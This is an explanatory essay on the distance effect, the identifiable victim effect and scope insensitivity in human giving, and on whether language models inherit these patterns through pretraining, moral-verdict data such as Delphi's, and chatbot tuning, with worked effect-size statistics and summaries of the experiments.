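# Distance, identified victims and numbers: whether language models inherit human patterns of judgment about aid

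## Three patterns in human judgments about aid

People tend to feel more obliged to help a stranger nearby than one on another continent. They help one known person more than people who appear only in a statistic, and their gifts rise little when the number in danger goes from hundreds to thousands. Psychologists and economists have spent decades measuring these patterns, and some of the results have failed to replicate. Philosophers disagree about whether the patterns are mistakes. A newer question is whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pick up these patterns from the enormous quantities of human writing they learn from.

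### Singer's pond and Schelling's hospitals

By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, the moral philosopher Singer (1972) put the cost of keeping them alive for a year at £464 million, or about £50 each. Aid from all sources then stood at roughly £65 million. Singer argued that the way people in rich countries reacted could not be justified.

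Singer's argument has two premises. The first is that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. The second is that if we can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. A sacrifice counts as comparable if we would cause something else as bad, do something wrong in itself, or fail to promote a good that matters as much. Singer also offers a weaker principle, which he thinks is enough for the Bengal case: if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, we ought to. In his illustration, now the best-known example in the field, a man walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. He ought to wade in and pull the child out, because muddy clothes are insignificant and the child's death would be very bad.

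Few people dispute the verdict about the pond. The principle behind it is harder to accept because, as Singer himself points out, it takes no account of distance. On his view, a neighbor's child ten yards away and a Bengali ten thousand miles away have the same claim to our help. He grants that nearness may make us more likely to help, but this does not show that we ought to help the nearer person first. He also grants that we may be better placed to judge what a nearby person needs, which would be a good reason to start at home, but he thinks fast transport and trained relief workers have mostly removed this reason. So his claim is that distance in itself makes no moral difference, once we set aside differences in what we know and can do. Other philosophers have replied that distance, or something that usually comes with it, does limit the duty to aid.

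The principle also applies regardless of how many other people could help. A bystander at the pond is no less obliged to act because others are also doing nothing. "Numbers" in this part of Singer's paper refers to possible helpers, and his argument there does not settle how a duty should grow with the number of victims.

The economist Thomas Schelling drew a different contrast in his 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) opens with it. When a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, people flood the post office with coins for her. But few people give money when they hear that, without a sales tax, hospitals in Massachusetts will deteriorate and cause a barely perceptible rise in preventable deaths. The patients who will die in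 those hospitals are statistical victims, people who will be harmed but whom we know only as part of a number or a probability.

Schelling used the contrast to work out how to value public spending that saves lives. According to Banzhaf (2020), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL), Part III*, he declined to say what a particular, known person's life is worth, a question he thought too "awesome" for an economist. He asked instead what it is worth to make death less frequent, and to whom, and answered that the people at risk should set the value. Governments could then price a safer road by asking what its users would pay for a small reduction in their own risk.

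### Three effects that vary separately

The *distance effect* is the tendency to think we have a weaker duty to help people who are physically far away. Someone shows this effect if she thinks she must pay for an injured stranger's treatment when the stranger is in her own town, but that paying for the same treatment would merely be generous if the stranger were abroad.

The *identifiable victim effect* is the tendency to give more to a specific, known victim than to victims described only by statistics. Jenni and Loewenstein's example is Jessica McClure, an eighteen-month-old who spent 58 hours trapped in a well in 1987. Her family received over $700,000 in donations. They point out that the same money could have saved hundreds of children if donors had spent it on preventive health care, which is hard to raise money for.

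*Scope insensitivity* is a response that grows much less than in proportion to the number of people who would be helped. For example, a donor might give $20 to protect a hundred people from a flood and $25 to protect ten thousand, when a proportional gift would be $2,000. A limited budget explains some of the gap, so scope insensitivity is not necessarily an error. In a related finding about proportions, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic note in *Sympathy and callousness* that ten deaths in a community of 200 cause great concern, while the same number of deaths spread over a large population causes much less.

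Famous examples tend to mix these effects together. Singer's neighbor's child is near, but also visible, specific and alone. The Bengali is far away, and is also a person whose name Singer will never know, one among nine million. A reader who feels less pull toward the refugee could be responding to any of this. Schelling's pair has the same problem, since the girl is one child certain to die soon and the hospital patients are an unknown number of people at slightly higher risk. It takes only a little imagination to pull distance and identification apart:

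| | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | A child drowning in the pond in front of you | A named seven-year-old in Mali whose photograph you have seen |
| Statistical | Future patients of your own declining local hospital | Refugees on another continent, known to you only as a total |

The number of victims can change within any of the four cells. A charity can name and photograph eight children as well as one, and a hospital's decline may lead to ten deaths or a thousand. An experiment on one effect therefore has to hold the other two fixed, and even that may not be enough. In *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, Nagel and Waldmann observe that a nearby victim usually differs from a distant one in other ways: we have more direct information about them, we more often belong to the same group, and our help is more likely to work.

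Identification also comes in degrees. A name, an age and a photograph make a victim vivid, but a specific victim can also be selected without the donor knowing anything about them. Small and Loewenstein (2003) tested this weaker form of identification in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, and one of their experiments has simple numbers that illustrate how researchers measure such effects.

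### How researchers express the size of an effect

In that experiment, people in public places around Pittsburgh earned $5 for filling in a survey and then read a letter asking for donations to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes. The letter described four families without naming them. In one version the charity had already decided which family would get the house, and in the other it would decide later. Neither version told readers which family would get it. Readers of the "already decided" letter gave $2.93 on average, and the others gave $2.33.

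Whether sixty cents is a lot depends on how much donors differ from one another anyway. *Cohen's d* takes this into account. It is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s, where s = √{[(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)}

Here M is a group's mean, n is its size, and s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' standard deviations, which measure how widely individual gifts vary around the mean. Small and Loewenstein report standard deviations of $2.25 (118 people) and $2.31 (116 people). Pooling them gives about $2.28, so the $0.60 difference between the two means is about 0.26 standard deviations.

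One way to get a feel for the scale is to pick one person at random from each group and ask how often the one from the higher group gives more. If gifts follow a bell curve, the answer is about 53 percent of the time for a d of 0.1, 57 percent for 0.26 and 64 percent for 0.5. With a d of zero it would be 50 percent. (Real gifts rarely follow a bell curve. In the Habitat experiment many people gave nothing and many gave all $5.)

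The scatter in the denominator of d has a different source when the subject is a language model. In a human experiment, it comes mainly from differences between people. When one model answers the same question hundreds of times, it comes from randomness in how the model picks its words. That scatter may be very small, in which case a gap of a few cents can produce a large d. The same d may therefore represent quite different amounts of money in a model and in a group of donors.

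Some studies report *partial eta squared* instead. It measures how much of the variation in responses is associated with one factor, after setting aside the variation explained by the experiment's other factors. It equals the factor's sum of squares divided by that sum plus the error sum of squares, so it lies between 0 and 1. The Habitat figures give a value of about .017, so the wording of the letter accounted for a little under 2 percent of the variation in gifts. A value printed as .000 means the factor accounted for less than 0.05 percent.

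### Three questions that people run together

Each pattern raises three questions that need separate answers: whether people show it, whether a language model shows it, and whether it is a mistake.

Singer separates the facts about how people judge from the question of how they should judge. He accepts that people do not judge as he says they should, but denies that this counts against him, since he never set out to describe how people judge. Anyone who rejects his conclusion has to find a fault in the principle or in the reasoning. Singer also considers why societies might treat famine relief as optional. Perhaps they do so because a society can survive without helping outsiders but not without rules against killing. He says this might explain the attitude but would not justify it.

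Models may also show different patterns from people. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, a large test of the identifiable victim effect in 16 models, points out that training text contains a great many humanitarian stories and persuasive appeals, which often feature one identifiable victim. Even if such appeals turned out to barely change what donors give, a model could still learn from them that a request for money should be about one named child. The model would then have copied the habits of fundraisers. Later training could also remove from a model a pattern that people show strongly.

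The word "bias" causes the most confusion here because it implies that a pattern is a mistake before anyone has settled the moral question. Raiyan introduces the identifiable victim effect as a cognitive bias and asks whether models inherit "affective irrationalities" from people. Jenni and Loewenstein found that scholars disagreed about the effect. Some deplored the emphasis on identified victims as irrational, and others praised it as humanizing. By their account, the philosopher Allan Gibbard held that it is immoral not to act when identifiable lives can be saved. Even Schelling may not have thought the disparity an error. According to Econlib's second-hand account, he compared a community that spends millions to rescue a trapped miner with the same community refusing to spend $200,000 on a guardrail that would save one life a year on average. He saw nothing economically irrational in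 this, because abandoning a known person in distress is different from accepting a small risk on the road. "Effect" and "pattern" are better words because they leave the question open until someone has argued that the judgment is mistaken.

### Where models meet requests for help

This matters in practice because donors have begun asking ChatGPT and similar tools about causes and where to give (NonProfit PRO, *How AI Search Is Changing Donor Discovery for Nonprofits*). The BBB Wise Giving Alliance, which monitors American charities, runs an AI adviser for donors called AskGive that draws only on its own vetted material. The influence so far looks small. In a December 2025 survey of more than 1,500 American adults, only 7 percent of donors said that AI summaries influenced their choices (The NonProfit Times, *AI Generated Info Not Swaying Some Donors*). Models can also write donation appeals,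 and in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) their appeals did better than those written by people.

Researchers have also tested models on deciding who gets help first. *Street-Level AI* (2025) had models choose which of two households should get transitional housing, a longer and more intensive form of support than the emergency shelter the other household would get. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) tested models on ranking need in homeless services. These experiments do not show that any agency has handed such decisions to a model. But if a model shares the identifiable victim effect, it could rank an applicant whose file contains a vivid story above an equally needy applicant whose file contains only figures.

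How a model could come to share it depends on how developers build models. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and a vast body of text. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers to make the piece that actually came next more probable. The result is a *base model*, which only continues text. Given the first half of a charity appeal, it writes a plausible second half. In *instruction tuning*, developers train the base model further on examples of requests with good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it. *Preference training* usually follows. Raters, who may be people or other models, compare answers, and training rewards the model for the kind they prefer. In one common method, reinforcement learning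 from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate model to predict the ratings, then use its predictions as the reward. In another, direct preference optimization (DPO), they train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers directly, without that separate model. An *instruction-tuned model* has gone through instruction tuning and, in most cases, preference training.

*Inheritance* means that a pattern appears in a model's judgments because it was in the human text, labels or ratings used to train it. The base model can learn the pattern from fundraising appeals, and raters who prefer the warmer of two answers can strengthen it later in training.

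## How human judgments pass into a language model

Human judgments about aid can enter a language model through four kinds of training data: the general text it learns from first, collections of moral verdicts, the example answers used in instruction tuning, and the ratings used in preference training. Researchers have studied general text and moral verdicts closely but know less about what example answers and ratings contribute.

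### General text

Most of the text a language model learns from is general text that people wrote for other purposes. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that models tend to repeat the most common patterns of usage because they learn by predicting words. Models can pick up moral attitudes along with these patterns, because people write about stealing in words of blame and about helping in words of praise.

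Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for moral attitudes in BERT, an early language model that Google trained mainly on English books and Wikipedia. They turned verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions ("Should I lie?") and used BERT to convert each question into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers that represents the sentence. They then computed the direction along which these vectors varied most. Acts that people condemn fell toward one end and acts that people praise toward the other. This is not very surprising, because the researchers had picked verbs that ranged from good to bad. The positions of other phrases also roughly matched the judgments of two groups of human raters, which is stronger evidence, since nobody had trained BERT on moral questions. The direction accounted for only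 about a quarter of the variation among the vectors, and Schramowski and colleagues warn that it may reflect one particular part of English-speaking society.

General text also includes charity appeals. A model could learn from them that fundraisers tend to build an appeal around one named child, and from news reports and fundraising advice that people give generously to such children. A model that has to divide a budget may then give the named child more if its training text makes that the most likely continuation, even though neither lesson is a judgment that the child has a stronger claim.

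Scope insensitivity could also pass through text. Writers call a flood "devastating" whether it killed a hundred people or ten thousand, so the words a model learns to associate with a disaster may hardly change with the death toll. The distance effect could arise because English-language writers describe lives near them in more detail than lives far away. These mechanisms are plausible, but BERT's moral direction is not evidence for any of them, because it shows only that general approval and disapproval can pass through text.

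### Moral verdicts and the case of Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a model called Delphi online, and the public sent it more than four million queries. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues had trained it directly on people's moral judgments, as they describe in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Delphi labeled "helping a friend" good and "helping a friend spread fake news" bad. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

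Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. The peer-reviewed account by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, lists four sources:

| Source | Judgments | What crowdworkers did |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Wrote rules of thumb about everyday situations and judged the actions in them |
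| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Wrote seven-sentence stories containing a moral and an immoral action |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Marked whether social media posts were offensive and whom they targeted |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Labeled clear-cut cases as ethical or unethical |

The Delphi team used templates to turn all of this into questions with short answers. The workers were mostly educated, white and American. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, add that much of the raw material came from Reddit, particularly "Am I the Asshole", a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. They report that the team also asked crowdworkers whether a model's verdicts were plausible, and took the majority view of three workers as the correct label.

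Delphi matched the crowdworkers' verdicts on new examples 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 79.5 percent for GPT-4, which had no special training on them. Jiang and colleagues also found that Delphi reached 86.9 percent when trained on a thousandth of the examples, fewer than two thousand. The underlying model had already learned from general text and common-sense exercises, so a small set of verdicts may mostly have taught it how to express attitudes it could already reproduce.

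Verdicts of this kind could carry a distance effect if workers wrote "you should" about helping a neighbor and "it's nice" about helping a stranger abroad. Their format alone could also produce scope insensitivity, because "it's good" is a fair answer both to paying for one child's operation and to paying for a hundred. A model trained only on that answer would not learn how much more the hundred matter.

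People's moral verdicts may also differ from what they do with their money. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi standard morality questionnaires. It ranked care and fairness highest and loyalty to one's own group lowest, much as they had expected from the views of young, English-speaking North Americans. It also agreed with every item on impartial beneficence, the view that everyone's welfare counts equally. A model can evidently learn the principles people profess even where their giving follows a different pattern.

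Talat and colleagues object to the whole approach. They point out that some of Delphi's verdicts, such as "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, are not moral judgments. They also reject the claim that Delphi only describes what people think, arguing that giving verdicts on new situations is prescribing, whatever the model's makers intended. In their view, an average of opinions cannot replace ethics, which develops through argument and dissent from accepted norms. Jiang and colleagues say they released the Norm Bank as a record of what particular people judged, without endorsing those judgments as correct.

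### Example answers and ratings

A model learns from the example answers used in instruction tuning how their writers think a helpful assistant responds. If a user asks which of two charities to support, an example answer that compares how many people each charity helps per dollar would make the model less prone to the identifiable victim effect, while one that dwells on a girl pictured in a charity's brochure would make it more prone. Developers of commercial models seldom publish these examples, so outsiders usually cannot tell which kind is more common.

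Ratings could have a similar influence. If raters often prefer the warmer answer when a request mentions a sick girl by name, the model learns to respond more warmly whenever a request mentions a particular person. It might then also recommend giving more money, though this is conjecture.

Ratings would also be a poor way to catch the problem. A rater who compares two answers about one girl does not see what the model would have said about a thousand children, so she cannot mark it down for any inconsistency. Maximilian Maier, a psychologist at University College London, made a similar point about other biases in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). He told PsyPost that people's ratings of answers are not enough to detect such biases, and that researchers need to test systematically for inconsistent responses. He also mentioned a study in which people rated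 advice from models as slightly more moral and trustworthy than an expert ethicist's.

### Rival explanations

A model that gives more to a named child may be imitating a human participant rather than showing an inherited pattern of judgment. Researchers often give models questionnaires written for people, and a model whose training text includes psychology papers can answer as a typical participant would. In *A moral Turing test*, two older GPT-3.5 models reproduced the well-known finding that people are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they do not have to push the victim themselves. The dilemmas came from widely discussed published research, so the models could have learned the finding from descriptions of it.

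Alternatively, the model may be following the conventions of charity appeals. Models are clearly good at using them. In the first study of *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, model-written appeals raised more money than human-written ones. Tailoring an appeal to the reader made no detectable difference to donations, which suggests that the models' advantage came from general skill at writing appeals. A model could focus an appeal on one child and still divide money evenly when asked to divide it.

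A model may also arrive at a similar shortcut without copying it from anyone. If training discourages extreme recommendations, for example, the model may suggest a moderate sum whether there are a hundred victims or ten thousand. This would look like scope insensitivity even if no human rater had shown it.

These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Base model | Tuned model | Changed prompt |
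|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance from text | Shows the pattern | Keeps it unless tuning removes it | Pattern survives a change of role or format |
| Inheritance from example answers or ratings | Shows little or nothing | Shows the pattern that the writers or raters favored | Pattern survives a change of role or format |
| Playing a participant | Shows it in text that reads like an experiment | Shows it when asked to answer as a participant | Pattern fades when the prompt asks for the best advice |
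| Following the conventions of appeals | Shows it when continuing an appeal | Shows it when writing or answering an appeal | Pattern fades when the same facts come as a plain list |
| Reaching a similar shortcut | No firm prediction | May change with tuning unrelated to victims | Pattern depends on details that do not affect people |

Real results will be harder to interpret, because an instruction to give the best advice might suppress an inherited pattern as well as end a performance. Base models are also hard to test. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, mostly used instruction-tuned models because base models often respond unreliably to conversational prompts. If a base model's answers are close to random, it will seem to lack the pattern even if the pattern was common in its training text.

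### Biases that appeared after chatbot tuning

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) made the best-known attempt to trace moral biases to a stage of training, in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. In their first study, they gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, and in most of these, following a moral rule conflicted with bringing about a better result, in settings such as medically assisted suicide or blowing the whistle on an employer. The other nine were collective action problems, where self-interest competes with the common good, such as whether to save water at home during a drought.

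The models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems. In the moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing, than people did. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it didn't.

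The second study, with 474 people, varied the wording of the question. Suppose you hate your job, but it helps a lot of people. You could be asked "Do you quit?" or "Do you stay?", and a consistent person says yes to exactly one. Someone who always prefers inaction will answer no to the first and yes to the second. Someone who tends to say no may answer no to both, which amounts to recommending both staying and quitting. Most of the models showed this bias toward "no", but people did not. The third study found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, with 491 people for comparison. 404 Media reports an average gap between the two wordings of 4.6 percentage points in people and 9.8 to 33.7 points across the four models.

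*Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper, describes some prompts that asked models for advice and others that asked them to imitate a research participant. Dolan reports that the biases appeared across prompting methods, so imitating a participant does not explain these results well.

In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the version tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. According to Dolan, the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes-no biases, while the base model and Centaur did not. Since Centaur was tuned too, the biases probably come from something in the tuning for chatbot use rather than from tuning in general.

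Language models may not simply inherit omission bias from human writing. The bias is common in people, but the base model did not show it. Raters who preferred cautious answers could have introduced it during tuning. So could developers who trained the model to avoid causing harm, in which case it would only resemble the human bias. The yes-no bias is even less likely to be inherited, because people hardly show it. Cheung and colleagues claim only "some evidence" that tuning is the source. Their comparison covers one family of models. It also treats chatbot tuning as a single step, so it cannot separate the effect of example answers from the effect of ratings.

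The study shows that tuning can probably add a moral bias that a base model lacks, so we can't assume that a tuned model's judgments about aid come from general text. The study did not vary how far away victims were, whether they were identified, or how many there were.

The yes-no bias itself has turned out to be several things. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models on twenty dilemmas, with 1.35 million trials in all. For each dilemma he measured how much more often a model endorsed the same course of action when "yes" expressed it than when "no" did. Call this gap d₁ when "yes" is the first option on the page and d₂ when "no" is. Then

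pull of the word = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

pull of the position = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

The gap ranges from −1 to +1 and is zero for a consistent respondent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning turned off, had a d₁ of −0.91. Of this, −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the option printed last, which puts d₂ at −0.49. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model had no detectable preference for approving or rejecting. GPT-5.6-Luna, without reasoning, had almost no gap on the ordinary yes-no test (−0.08), but with neutral labels it favored the affirmative verdict by 0.42.

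Tests of judgments about aid could have the same problem. A model biased toward the word "no" might say there is no duty to help either a nearby or a distant stranger, which would hide any difference in how it judges the two cases. Huang avoided this problem by letting models state their decision in free text and having a second model record it. The results agreed closely with ratings on a numerical scale (a median correlation of 0.87).

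### Larger models agree more with people, errors included

Several studies have tested whether models come closer to human moral judgments as they get larger. Most use the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, found that models' preferences broadly matched people's, such as saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but tended to be more rigid. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested 52 models and found that proprietary models and open models with more than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) made judgments relatively close to people's, but newer versions were not always closer than older ones.

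Takemoto's 2026 study covers 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to about a trillion parameters. For each of nine factors, including age, social status, fitness and the number of people at risk, he measured how much a change in that factor alone altered the chance that a model would spare someone. This gives nine numbers for each model, m₁ to m₉, and nine for people, h₁ to h₉. The distance between them is

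D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

The distance D fell in proportion to S^−0.10, where S is the number of parameters. Making a model ten times larger therefore reduces D by about 21 percent, and halving D would take a model roughly a thousand times larger. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering had a D about 16 percent lower than others of their size.

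These figures depend on how the researchers worded their questions. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings of this kind are unreliable. Takemoto's 2026 study uses the same methods as his earlier work, so the objection probably applies to it too. Some of the improvement with size could come from larger models being less sensitive to labels.

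Even if the trend is real, a small D does not mean good judgment, because a model gets a smaller D when it shares human prejudices. Suppose people spare a fit pedestrian ten percentage points more often than a heavy one. A model that ignores fitness adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the sum under the square root, while a model with the same prejudice as people adds nothing.

Collecting more judgments does not solve the problem. Mistakes that come from one rater's carelessness or unusual views tend to cancel out in a large enough sample. But a mistake that most raters share stays in the average, and a model that predicts the average more accurately will reproduce the mistake more accurately. If the distance effect is a mistake, it is a shared one, since so many people feel less obliged to help strangers far away. The model would learn the effect in the same way, and get the same score, if it were a sound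 judgment.

Jiang and colleagues concede that a model like Delphi, which generalizes from crowdsourced moral judgments, is open to the prejudices its crowdworkers share. They propose combining such learning with principles imposed from above, following the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that ethical theory should sometimes correct common judgments and sometimes give way to them. Someone would still have to decide, on grounds other than the judgments themselves, which common judgments about aid need correcting.

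## The identifiable victim effect in people

A model can inherit a preference for identified victims from people's judgments only if people have that preference. Experiments published between 2003 and 2007 suggested that people have a strong one. A later meta-analysis found a much smaller average effect across many studies, and two replications published in 2024 found none.

### A victim chosen but not described

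In two tests, the Habitat for Humanity letters and a game at Carnegie Mellon University, Small and Loewenstein fixed who the victim was without describing them. In the game, each student began with $10 in tokens, and half then lost the money by drawing a card marked "LOSE". Each student who still had money drew the number of one who had lost it, and could give that person any part of the $10. Some drew the number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it just afterwards. Nobody found out whose number they had drawn.

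Students who already had a number gave $3.42 on average, and the others gave $2.12. The effect size (d) was about 0.59 over 76 decisions, more than double the 0.26 from the Habitat letters. About the same share of students in each group gave something, but 46 percent of those with a number gave at least half of their money, compared with 19 percent of the others. Students couldn't learn anything about a person from a number, so sympathy for a particular kind of person cannot explain the gap. However, everyone in a session played the same version, so a few sessions with unusually generous students could have skewed the result.

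### Rokia and the famine figures

The best-known demonstration is in *Sympathy and callousness*, where Small, Loewenstein and Slovic compared an appeal for one hungry girl with an appeal based on statistics about hunger. People at a university in Pennsylvania earned $5 for filling in a survey about technology and then read a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. Some letters gave only figures, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi and the 11 million Ethiopians who needed food aid. Others had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old from Mali who faced severe hunger, and said any donation would go to her.

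In the first of four studies, with 121 people, half the participants began by reading a short lesson about the identifiable victim effect, with the rescue of Jessica McClure as its example. The average gifts were:

| | Famine figures | Rokia |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| Lesson about the effect | $1.26 | $1.36 |

The lesson nearly closed the gap, but only because people gave less to Rokia. Small and her colleagues worried that participants had taken the lesson as a hint to give her less. In a second study of 99 people, half read that people react "more strongly" to specific victims, and the other half read that people react "less strongly" to statistics. The wording made no detectable difference.

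Adding the famine figures to Rokia's letter lowered gifts, as the lesson had. In the third study, 159 people gave an average of $2.38 when the letter described only Rokia, $1.14 when it gave only the figures, and $1.43 when it included both. In the last study, 165 people either solved arithmetic problems or described how words such as "baby" made them feel before they read a letter. Gifts to Rokia averaged $1.19 after the arithmetic and $2.34 after the questions about feelings, while gifts in response to the figures barely differed. Every group did one of these tasks first, so the arithmetic may have lowered gifts to Rokia, or the questions about feelings may have raised them.

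These letters differ in more than whether the victim is identified. Readers of Rokia's letter learned that their money would change her life for the better, while readers of the figures learned nothing about what a gift would achieve. With millions of people in need, a few dollars may have looked pointless, a "drop in the bucket" problem that Small and her colleagues acknowledge. Donors may have given more to Rokia because their money seemed likely to achieve more. The experiment shows that one fundraising text did better than another, which is weaker evidence about identification than the game with numbers provides.

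### One child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, used a more controlled comparison. Students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem read that either one child or a group of eight would die without a new drug, which cost 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) in total in both cases. Only some students also saw each child's age, name and photograph. For the single-child version, Kogut and Ritov cut individual faces out of the group portrait, so that the same eight children appeared in both versions.

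The students in these first experiments only said what they would give. Kogut and Ritov then repeated the design with real money in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (2005), where students could donate the 20 shekels they had just earned. Another experiment in that paper replaced the sick children with gifted children from poor families who needed money for a special study program. The average gifts, in shekels, were:

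| Experiment | One child, identified | One child, anonymous | Group, identified | Group, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick children, hypothetical (247 students) | 83.90 | 47.17 | 43.48 | 44.11 |
| Sick children, hypothetical (112 students) | 52.90 | 36.10 | 29.90 | 45.40 |
| Sick children, real money (153 students) | 10.71 | 6.59 | 5.03 | 8.17 |
| Gifted children from poor families, hypothetical (112 students) | 79.58 | 20.51 | 33.04 | 71.96 |

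(The 247 students in the first row include some who saw only an age, or an age and a name.)

In every row, identification raised gifts to one child but not to a group, a pattern called the *singularity effect*. A smaller experiment with real money had a similar result. In it, 78 students who had earned ten shekels each gave 6.37 shekels to one identified child and 3.22 to eight. The preference for the single child disappeared when students saw both appeals side by side.

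Kogut and Ritov also tested whether cost could explain the result, since the drug had cost eight times as much per child when there was only one. When they set the price at 200,000 shekels for one child and 1.6 million for eight, students still offered more for the single child (38.62 shekels against 27.85). In a separate survey, students thought the appeals were equally likely to reach their targets.

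In every row of the table, people gave less to a group when they could see the children's faces, although in the first row the difference was less than one shekel. With real money, the drop from 8.17 shekels to 5.03 was statistically significant. Kogut and Ritov called it surprising, as they had expected identification to make no difference to donations to groups. It is hard to see why eight photographs of sick children would put donors off.

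Chance may partly explain these results. The amounts people offered varied widely, and most of the averages come from about thirty students. For the identified gifted child, the standard deviation was 158 shekels, twice the average, so a few very generous answers could have raised the average a lot. Kogut and Ritov analyzed logarithms of the amounts to limit this problem. Some of their results still only just reached statistical significance, though the result with 20 shekels of real money reached it easily.

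### What might cause the effect

Small and Loewenstein report that Jenni and Loewenstein proposed four causes of the effect in 1997. The first is that identified victims are more vivid. The second is that their harm is certain, while a statistical victim's is only probable. The third is that people judge identified victims after something has gone wrong, when it is easier to assign blame. The fourth is that an identified victim makes up the whole group at risk. Rescuing Jessica McClure saved one out of one, while a guardrail saves one driver out of many thousands. In their tests, Jenni and Loewenstein found strong support only for the fourth cause, the share of the affected group that is saved.

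The share of victims saved cannot fully explain the effect. Kogut and Ritov's donors would save either all the children in danger or none of them, whether there was one child or eight. In both versions of the Habitat letter, the family came from the same list of four. Certainty of harm did not vary in these experiments either, as every sick child would die without the drug.

Some evidence supports vividness as an explanation. Kogut and Ritov added details about the single child one at a time. The average offer was 47 shekels for an anonymous child, 26 when students knew the child's age, 73 when they also knew the name and 84 when they saw a photograph as well. Only the version with the photograph differed reliably from the anonymous one. But vividness does not explain why a number on a slip of paper raised gifts in the game at Carnegie Mellon, or why showing eight photographs did not increase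 giving.

Kogut and Ritov explained the effect by distress. They asked students how worried, upset and sad they felt, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the experiment with 112 students and sick children, distress averaged 5.3 for the identified child, about 4.0 for the anonymous child and 4.4 for a group of children, identified or not. For the single child, distress followed the same pattern as gifts. When they adjusted for distress, the interaction between identification and number fell just short of significance (p = .077, compared with less than .009 before), and they concluded that distress accounts for at least part of the effect. These students had stated their gifts before rating their feelings, so some may have reported distress that matched the sum they had offered. But the 78 students who gave real money rated their feelings first, and they too felt more distress about one child than about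 eight. Still, the correlation between distress and gifts in that experiment was only .23, so distress accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in gifts.

Other measurements of emotion give less support to the idea that identified victims attract more money because they cause stronger feelings. In *Sympathy and callousness*, people who read about Rokia gave more than twice as much as people who read the famine figures, but did not report significantly stronger feelings. Small and Loewenstein asked 42 students who had read a Habitat letter about their sympathy, their sense of responsibility and whether they had imagined the family's situation. Their answers hardly depended on whether Habitat had already chosen the family. The students had no money to give away, which may have dulled their reactions, and people may be poor at reporting what moves them. Even so, the experiments do not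 establish that stronger feelings cause the larger donations.

### A small average that may be smaller still

Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 results and found an average correlation of .05 between identification and helping. This corresponds to a d of about 0.1 for two groups of equal size. In the first Rokia study, d was nearly 0.5, even counting the people who had read the lesson.

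The average conceals some variation. According to the abstract of *The identifiable victim effect*, the effect was reliable mainly in studies of single victims, or in studies with features such as a photographed child, poverty, little responsibility for the need and a request for money. Rokia's letter has all of these. People may really favor an identified victim under these conditions, but researchers may also have studied them most often after the early successes, when a positive result was easier to publish.

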